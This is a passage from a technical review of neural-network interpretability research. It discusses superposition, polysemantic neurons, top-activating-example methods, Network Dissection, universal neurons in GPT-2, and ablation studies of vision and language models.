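Later theoretical work confirmed that a layer can compute many more functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni and colleagues (2024), constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs, provided that few inputs are on at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of them are on. The readout for each pair averages all the neurons connected to both inputs, and no neuron is dedicated to a single AND. The width at which this construction is guaranteed to work is impractically large because it includes the eighth power of a logarithm, a factor that Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million inputs.

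Computing features in superposition also requires a wider layer than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider constant-depth networks whose weights can be set to output a list of $n$ ANDs in any order. These networks need a width of at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$, whereas about $\log n$ dimensions are enough to store the answers. For a million ANDs, ignoring constants, that is roughly 4,500 neurons compared with 20 dimensions. A layer that computes features may therefore have far fewer of them per neuron than one that only stores them, but it can still have hundreds.

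One apparent example of training finding such a solution turned out to be misleading. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that a connection around the hidden layer mixed the inputs together, which in effect added an unintended linear term to the task. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues point out that these were single training runs and that the complete mechanism remains unknown.

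In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100, but imperfectly. The exponent matters because two errors of 0.8 add up to 1.28 when squared, which is more than a single error of 1, but only 0.82 when raised to the fourth power.

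In the fourth-power network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The researchers tested this description by moving one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons that encoded another. The network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. This is strong evidence that this small network uses these groups of neurons as its units. On average, its outputs were only about 81% as large as they should have been.

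So with the same true features and number of neurons, whether the neurons were dedicated to single features depended on an exponent in the loss function. Squared error doesn't always produce dedicated neurons, since the absolute-value networks minimised it and still used neurons for more than one feature. Language models minimise a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, so we can't infer directly from either result how much sharing to expect in them.

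*Compressed Computation* (2025) argues more broadly that the earlier toy models mostly test representation and that their computation is largely trivial. An absolute value or a ReLU depends on a single input, while most interesting features of an image or a sentence combine many. Nobody has yet reverse-engineered a trained network that combines many inputs in superposition across several layers.

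### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that many researchers and grantmakers wrongly treat the two as the same thing. In a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features start with one neuron each, and the layer is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but there are still no more features than dimensions, and the features don't interfere because their directions are still at right angles.

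A neuron can also come to represent more than one feature by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) studies autoencoders with at least as many neurons as features. Each feature starts with small random weights to every neuron, and a penalty on the activations gradually removes all but the strongest. With $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. If their weights to it have the same sign, the features interfere and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and the neuron keeps both features.

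For $n$ features and $m$ neurons, this predicts about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons, which roughly matched the experimental results. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The predicted number falls below 1 only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature. Features can therefore share neurons even when there are more than enough for each to have its own. However, no input in this setup contains two features at once, so sharing a neuron does not hurt performance. If features occurred together more often, training would favor separating them.

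In language models, some apparent polysemanticity also comes from the researcher's list of concepts. A neuron that activates for both the "lender" and "riverside" senses of "bank" may be a feature that detects the word itself, which the researcher has mistaken for a mix of two unrelated meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neurons' responses to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. The responses consistently overlapped more for the same word, in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

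### Useful activations that training didn't produce

All of these experiments trained the hidden layer, but training only the readout can be enough, as in the earlier XOR example with random hidden weights.

Hänni and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the AND task, according to Shi and colleagues. Suitable random one-layer networks already make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ neurons. The case of two inputs gives the idea. Suppose every weight is randomly +1 or −1. Some neurons then compute $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$, others $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and others $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, while the rest stay at zero. For inputs of 0 or 1,

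$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a-b) - \text{ReLU}(b-a)\right]$$

equals 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With many inputs, each neuron also picks up the others that happen to be on, and averaging over many neurons reduces this noise. Trained readouts are free to find such combinations. Being able to read a concept from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned the concept, especially if the layer is wide and the concept is simple.

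Even when training adjusts every weight, the hidden activations of a very wide network may barely change. Consider a network with $m$ hidden ReLU neurons and a single input $x$:

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_j a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j x)$$

Let each $a_j$ be +1 or −1, let the $w_j$ start as random numbers of about size 1, and train only the $w_j$. At $x = 1$, about half of the neurons are active. Moving each active neuron's $w_j$ by a small amount $\delta$, in the direction of its $a_j$, changes the output by

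$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \cdot \frac{m}{2} \cdot \delta = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\,\delta$$

To raise the output by 1, $\delta$ has to be $2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.02 for 10,000 neurons and 0.002 for a million. The active neurons' activations are typically around 0.8, so they hardly change, even though the network learns a great deal. Theorists call this *lazy training*. If a neuron in such a network responds neatly to some property, it almost certainly did so before training.

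Whether a wide network's activations are learned can depend on how its designers scaled the output, because width alone doesn't make training lazy. If the formula divides by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, $\delta$ has to be 2 at any width, and the activations must change substantially.

### Equal roles and unequal shares of the activations

A feature that a network has learned and uses may still be hard to see in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent features of an input, with a separate output for each. Once computed, the features therefore all have the same role, which is to determine one output.

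The simplest network took a list of binary inputs and had four hidden layers, with 64 neurons in the last. It was trained to output an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature was the value of one input, which was copied across four positions in the main experiments. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new data.

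Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the last hidden layer's variance each feature explained. If $\phi$ is the layer's activation vector minus its average, and $\hat\phi$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi$ from the feature's value, the share is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\langle \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert \phi \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, $\hat\phi$ is just the average activation vector for "yes" inputs or for "no" inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report in a later discussion of the experiment.

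Two features can affect the output equally even when one explains much more of the variance in the hidden layer, because the next layer can rescale each activation. Suppose one neuron is 6 when the easy feature is present and 0 otherwise, and another is 2 when the hard feature is present and 0 otherwise. If each feature occurs half the time, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total. With output weights of 1 and 3, each feature still adds 6 to the output when present.

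The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input, and affected its answer about the other feature only when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than for the easy one, as its smaller variance would suggest.

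Part of the gap comes from learning order. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the share of variance that feature explained kept growing long afterward, particularly while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network output all of them perfectly.

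The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. The two XOR networks described earlier compute the same answers with different hidden activations, and a regression on the final XOR value fully captures neither set. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, which accounts for any intermediate quantity computed from those inputs alone. A gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature scored slightly higher than the easy one.

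These imbalances can mislead anyone who judges what a network does from its largest activations. Researchers often simplify a layer by keeping only its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network still identified the easy feature perfectly with two components, but needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard feature. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters defined entirely by the easy feature. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other, on a standard measure, than either was to a network that computed only easy ones.

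Looking at single neurons doesn't avoid the problem. In the one network examined neuron by neuron, most neurons that carried information about the hard feature varied more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each neuron with whatever it responded to most would therefore label few with the hard feature, even though the network uses that feature to answer half of its questions. Some of the easy feature's prominence also doesn't come from learning, since a linear readout could recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

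These are small networks and artificial tasks, and the bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Networks trained with Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, eventually showed a slight bias toward the hard feature. In image networks without connections that skip layers, colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have them, shape explained the most, although they too learned colour first. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each picture and reduced the answers to two categories, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that easy features are always exaggerated.

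## What neurons respond to: observational studies

Researchers who study networks for photographs or text don't have a list of the true features, so they usually start from the neurons. They run a trained network on a large dataset, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate a given neuron, and try to name what the top inputs have in common. If a neuron's *top-activating examples* all show dogs, they call it a dog neuron.

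Much of the evidence that neurons are features in the concept sense comes from this method. The strength of that evidence depends on what the same method finds for directions that aren't neurons, and on whether a neuron's label still fits when the neuron is less strongly active.

### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the method as a formula:

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \phi(x) \cdot e_i$$

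Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images that the network wasn't trained on, $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 for neuron $i$ and 0 for the others. Any other vector can replace $e_i$. Szegedy and colleagues tried random vectors, first on a network for handwritten digits and then on AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs. The top images for a random vector seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron.

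"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes what the images have in common rather flexibly. It lists one neuron as sensitive to "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The images were judged by eye, without scores or a baseline of randomly chosen images. The result shows that a neuron isn't necessarily special just because the images that activate it most have something in common, but it doesn't show that random directions are as interpretable as neurons.

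### Scoring neurons against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this informal judgement with a score. They merged several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. They added colour labels automatically, bringing the total to more than a thousand concepts. They then scored each unit (a whole channel of a convolutional network) on how well it picks out the pixels belonging to each concept.

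For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the regions above that level. The score for a concept, summed over the dataset, is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area both marked and labelled}}{\text{area marked, labelled or both}}$$

A unit counts as a detector if its best score for any concept is above 0.04, and that concept becomes its label. A layer's overall score is its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors add only one to the total.

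The threshold of 0.04 is less demanding than the word "detector" suggests. A unit's marked regions cover roughly 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept also covers 0.5%, the unit qualifies when about 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the other 92% of the marked area falls on other things. For a concept that covers 5% of pixels, about 42% of the marked area must fall on the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't have a detector, because even a marked region entirely inside it would be too small. These figures are approximate, since the score leaves out images with no labels of the relevant kind. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

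They also asked raters to check the labels for AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, probably because the dataset has few words for simple edges and colour patterns.

The main experiment applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last convolutional layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer. It was just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo a rotation of its inputs. This is good evidence that the concepts on the list line up with neurons much more often than with random directions.

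Training seems to produce many of these detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if units come to represent what the task and data provide. But batch normalisation, a standard method of rescaling activations during training, considerably reduced the number of unique detectors while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

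Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units also increased the number of unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. This is weak evidence against the idea that every feature gets its own neuron in a large enough network, although the list of concepts or the demands of the task could also have limited the number.

### How both results can hold

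Szegedy and colleagues looked at about ten images per direction and chose a description afterwards. Bau and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance and tested each one on the top 0.5% of positions. In a set of 50,000 images, ten are only the top 0.02%. The ten images at the extreme of a random direction can easily be similar even if the direction doesn't track any listed concept over a wider range, so it can pass the informal test and fail the stricter one. Both results are also consistent with some random directions looking meaningful, since the rotated layer kept a fifth of its unique detectors.

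*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied why the top examples for a random direction have anything in common, using BERT, an early language model. Annotators noted any pattern they found in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
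|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice of sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators were therefore seeing at least some real patterns, although their standards varied a lot. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to come from the same few clusters.

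Suppose that activations are two-dimensional, with questions about songs near (5, 1), questions about mathematics near (3, 4), and everything else near zero. The top examples along the first axis are all about songs, and those along the second are all about mathematics. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), mathematics scores 5 and songs score 3.8, so the top examples are also about mathematics. All three directions look meaningful, but only because the top examples along each come from a single cluster.

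The similar rates of 80% and 82% show that a direction with no special status can pass the top-examples test about four times in five. They aren't evidence against neurons in MLP layers or convolutional networks, because the coordinates that the BERT paper calls neurons belong to the model's final hidden state, where the symmetry argument doesn't apply.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

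Because the inputs are clustered, the top examples also depend on which inputs the researcher uses. In the two-dimensional example, if a second dataset had no questions about songs but had a cluster of sentences about wars near (4, −2), the first axis would look like a war detector.

Coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer responded to different patterns in different datasets. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

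They did find some more consistent structure. For each coordinate and common word, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across five bands of activation. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the trends didn't carry over from one kind of text to another.

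Vision networks have the same problem, even though their units are more plausible candidates for features. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 22's label was "bookcase" with ADE20k (IoU 0.07) and "bus" with Pascal (IoU 0.048). Neuron 47's label changed from "pool table" to "airplane", and neuron 102's from "bathtub" to "cat".

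Such a change doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron may respond to one thing that the two datasets label differently. A neuron that detects rows of rectangles, for example, could match both "bookcase" and "bus" if neither dataset has a label for rows of rectangles. Neuron 73 was labeled "water" in one collection and "bird" in the other, but "water" also scored above 0.04 in the second, perhaps because many of the birds were on water. It is harder to think of a single property that would explain both "bathtub" and "cat".

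*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) addressed part of this by allowing logical combinations of concepts as labels, which described neurons better than single concepts did. But these better descriptions can support opposite conclusions about whether a neuron represents a single feature. A label such as "water and blue" may narrow down one feature, while "bathtub or cat" lists the different things a polysemantic neuron responds to.

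### Below the strongest activations

Even with a representative dataset, the top examples cover only a small part of a neuron's behaviour, as with the shared neurons in the toy networks that computed absolute values. Weak activations can matter more in total because they are much more common. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 0.1% of inputs that contain a cat and 1 on another 5%, for various reasons. Averaged over all inputs, the cats contribute 0.01 and the rest contribute 0.05. Every top example shows a cat, but five-sixths of what the neuron adds to the next layer comes from inputs without cats.

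Describing a neuron only by the inputs that activate it most seems to miss much of what it does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's effect on a vision network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs rather than concentrated in those that activate it most. It therefore recommends describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies a related flaw in how researchers test labels. Checking whether a neuron's top examples fit a label measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strong activations that the label covers. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the label "animal" has perfect recall but is a poor description, because the neuron doesn't respond to cats, horses or fish. A test must also include inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. The paper found that the F1-score, which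 accounts for both kinds of error, passed its sanity checks. It suggests that relying on top examples alone also contributed to the BERT illusion.

### How well people can predict a neuron

Experiments with human participants avoid labels. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images activated the unit more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units in nine vision models and collected over 130,000 responses.

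With natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time for all the models. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, they recognised it in about 60% of trials. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images and others on about one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made the units easier to interpret, although larger models might be expected to need less superposition and so have clearer neurons. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

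The 80% depends on an easy test, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply when they took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that were easy to interpret in the original test weren't always easy to interpret in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the top images, so there was no obvious point where a unit's behaviour changed from one type to another.

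Participants can also succeed without understanding the unit. If its top images are all fish and its bottom images are all dogs, they can choose the fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) therefore matched the two sets' categories as closely as they could. Accuracy for neurons in ResNet-50 was 78.8% before this control and 76.2% after it, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain most of the earlier success. But they concede that the control only partly worked. Participants in the same experiments did better with directions from a learned dictionary than with neurons.

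*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automatically scored each direction by how similar the images that activate it most look. In an early layer of ResNet-50, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single neurons. This is compatible with Network Dissection, which compared neurons with random directions, because neurons can be much better than a typical direction and still worse than directions chosen to fit the data.

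### What a few neurons leave out

An accurate explanation of one neuron can explain very little about the layer. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, measured this in AlexNet by comparing neurons with principal components. Accounting for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer takes 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons, about two-thirds of the layer's 4,096.

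This is a serious problem for anyone who draws conclusions about a whole layer from a handful of neurons, but it is weaker evidence about which units the network uses. No other set of 42 directions can account for more variance than the top 42 principal components, so neurons were bound to look worse on this measure. Even in a layer with one feature per neuron, it would take fewer components than neurons to explain the same variance if some features tended to occur together. And a network can rely heavily on a feature that explains little variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

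Dey and colleagues also tested interpretability. They arranged images in order along a neuron or a principal component and asked 22 participants to tell the ordered sequence from a shuffled one. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. But the task is easier when images change gradually along a direction, so participants might do badly with a neuron that is zero for most images and active for only a few, even if it is a clear detector.

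### Neurons that recur in separately trained networks

If a neuron reflects something about the task or the data, networks that start from different random weights should tend to develop it too. Pre-2025 studies of vision networks disagree on whether they do. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) summarise several of these studies in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. One found "very low similarity" between separately trained networks, and another found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. Others found particular neurons that recur across models, including detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture. Bau and colleagues found that three AlexNets with different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, but this could happen without any individual neurons matching.

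Gurnee and colleagues measured recurrence in language models. They trained no new networks but used five existing copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed, and recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons:

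$$\text{excess correlation} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{m,j} - \max_j \bar\rho_{m,j}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{m,j}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{m,j}$ is the correlation with the $j$-th random mixture. If the best matches average 0.8 and the best mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (slightly over 1%) were universal. The share was also slightly over 1% in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

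The models had the same architecture and training data, so models that differed in these would probably share even fewer neurons. But the 1% figure is not an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic, because the threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and a neuron can represent a single concept without being universal. For example, one network might have a neuron for "dog" where another has separate neurons for "puppy" and "adult dog", and the correlations between them could fall below the threshold.

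The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. They were mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to one uncommon concept. The other neurons' pre-activations were typically close to normally distributed. Adding many small independent influences produces such a distribution, so these neurons may well mix many features, although a neuron with random weights could look the same.

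*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of those found at one stage of training were still universal at the next. This supports the view that training produces them, because the models start with different weights, which can't by themselves explain why their neurons match.

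### Newer measurements on language models

Most of the evidence above about single neurons in vision networks predates 2025 and is best read as the history of the method. Recent work on language models has mainly measured the units of learned dictionaries, but its improvements to the tests could apply equally well to neurons.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, divided each SAE unit's activations into ten bands, from weakest to strongest. They showed a person or a language model four text excerpts from the same band and one that didn't activate the unit, and asked which was the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 units of a small language model, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the strongest bands. Accuracy fell at weaker activations but stayed well above chance.

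In another version, all five excerpts activated the unit, but one came from a different band. When four excerpts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, a language model identified the odd one out 51% of the time. Chance is 20%, and the model could have done no better than that if each unit only indicated whether a concept was present. Strong and weak activations therefore differ in meaning, even in units that researchers trained to be easier to interpret than neurons, so the trouble with top examples is probably not limited to neurons.

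### Tracking a property and using it

All of these methods relate inputs to activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes such explanations from those that relate a neuron's activation to the model's output, and the two kinds need different tests. Suppose two networks share the same hidden layer, but one uses it to name the animal in a picture and the other to name the background colour. Every neuron would have the same top examples, IoU scores and human ratings in both networks, even though a neuron that responds to dogs might be essential to the first and irrelevant to the second.

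Better datasets and stricter scoring can't remove this limitation, because none of these measurements depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. Recurrence across training runs is stronger circumstantial evidence, since separate networks are less likely to develop the same useless neuron. But they could also develop the same neuron because the property it responds to is easy to compute from the input, whether or not later layers use it. Ablation is a more direct test, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that ablating universal neurons made the model's predictions significantly worse.

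## What happens when neurons are changed: intervention studies

An intervention study changes a neuron's value while the network is running and measures the effect on the output. Unlike observation, this can show whether later layers use the neuron, and so whether it is a feature in the computational sense of a variable that the network uses.

### Ablation and how to score it

*Zero ablation* replaces a neuron's value with 0, and *mean ablation* replaces it with the neuron's average over a dataset. Suppose a language model is choosing between "are" and "is", and three neurons determine how strongly it prefers "are":

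$$m = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5h_3$$

After a plural subject, the activations are (3, 2, 4), so $m$ is 10. Over the whole dataset they average (1, 1, 4), and the third neuron is 4 for every input. Zero ablation of the third neuron lowers $m$ by 2, which makes the neuron look important. Mean ablation does not change $m$, because the neuron is always at its mean and so carries no information about the subject.

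A *circuit* is a small part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To check this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and then ablate the circuit itself. Arora and colleagues rescale both results so that 0 corresponds to ablating everything and 1 to the intact model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{rest ablated}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

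$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit ablated}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

In the example, mean-ablating all three neurons gives $m = 5$. If the circuit is just the first neuron, ablating the other two gives 9, so faithfulness is 0.8. Ablating the first neuron alone gives 6, so completeness is 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

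The two scores add up to 1 here only because $m$ is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that two neurons are both 1 for some input and close to 0 on average, and the next layer outputs their sum, capped at 1. Either neuron alone has a faithfulness of about 1. But its completeness is also about 1, because the other neuron alone keeps the output unchanged. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

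### Selective units in image classifiers

Early ablation studies of image networks seemed to show that the most interpretable neurons were not particularly important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

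Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. They then zero-ablated each unit and measured how much the network's overall performance dropped.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no clear relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate them most, might be misleading. They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes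 rather than features, so a wheel detector that responds to cars, trucks and bicycles would count as unselective.

They used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. The example with the constant neuron suggests the opposite, so neither method is always less damaging. A possible reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that many ReLU units are zero for most inputs, which makes zero a more typical value for them than their mean.

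The conclusion about selective units depended on averaging over classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and measured accuracy for each class separately. Ablating a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

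Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating selective units does little damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage than ablating other units to the class each unit affects most. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points. Taking the largest of 365 drops exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some class will always do badly by chance. But the worst-affected classes matched what the units responded to. For example, ablating the waterfall unit also lowered accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring", which is unlikely to be chance.

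### Removing trees and adding doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ablated groups of units in VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

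| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Within this layer, the 20 units are therefore nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The ranking didn't use the units' labels, so the match between the labels and the class is good evidence that the network uses what these units detect. Results were similar for the other classes.

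They then studied a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of churches. This time they chose units by their labels and measured the effect. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

Forcing 20 door units to high values added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change almost never produced a door in a tree or in the sky. So activating the door units isn't enough to produce a door, and their effect depends on the other activations nearby. Such units weren't always necessary either. In a similar network for kitchens, one unit tracked large windows fairly well, but the network often drew large windows while that unit was inactive.

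Each group had 20 units, and almost half of the tree pixels remained. The results support the idea that a small set of neurons can carry a concept, but not that each feature has its own neuron.

### A circuit for verb agreement

Most later work on circuits in language models used SAE units, because researchers generally believed that neurons were uninterpretable. Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons together. They tested the activations from before this mixing, which have special axes that the outputs lack.

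Arora and colleagues mainly studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads a beginning such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the metric is its preference for "have" over "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then mean-ablated all but the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They first ranked neurons by *integrated gradients*. This method moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value for one sentence in the pair to its value for the other, averages the metric's gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

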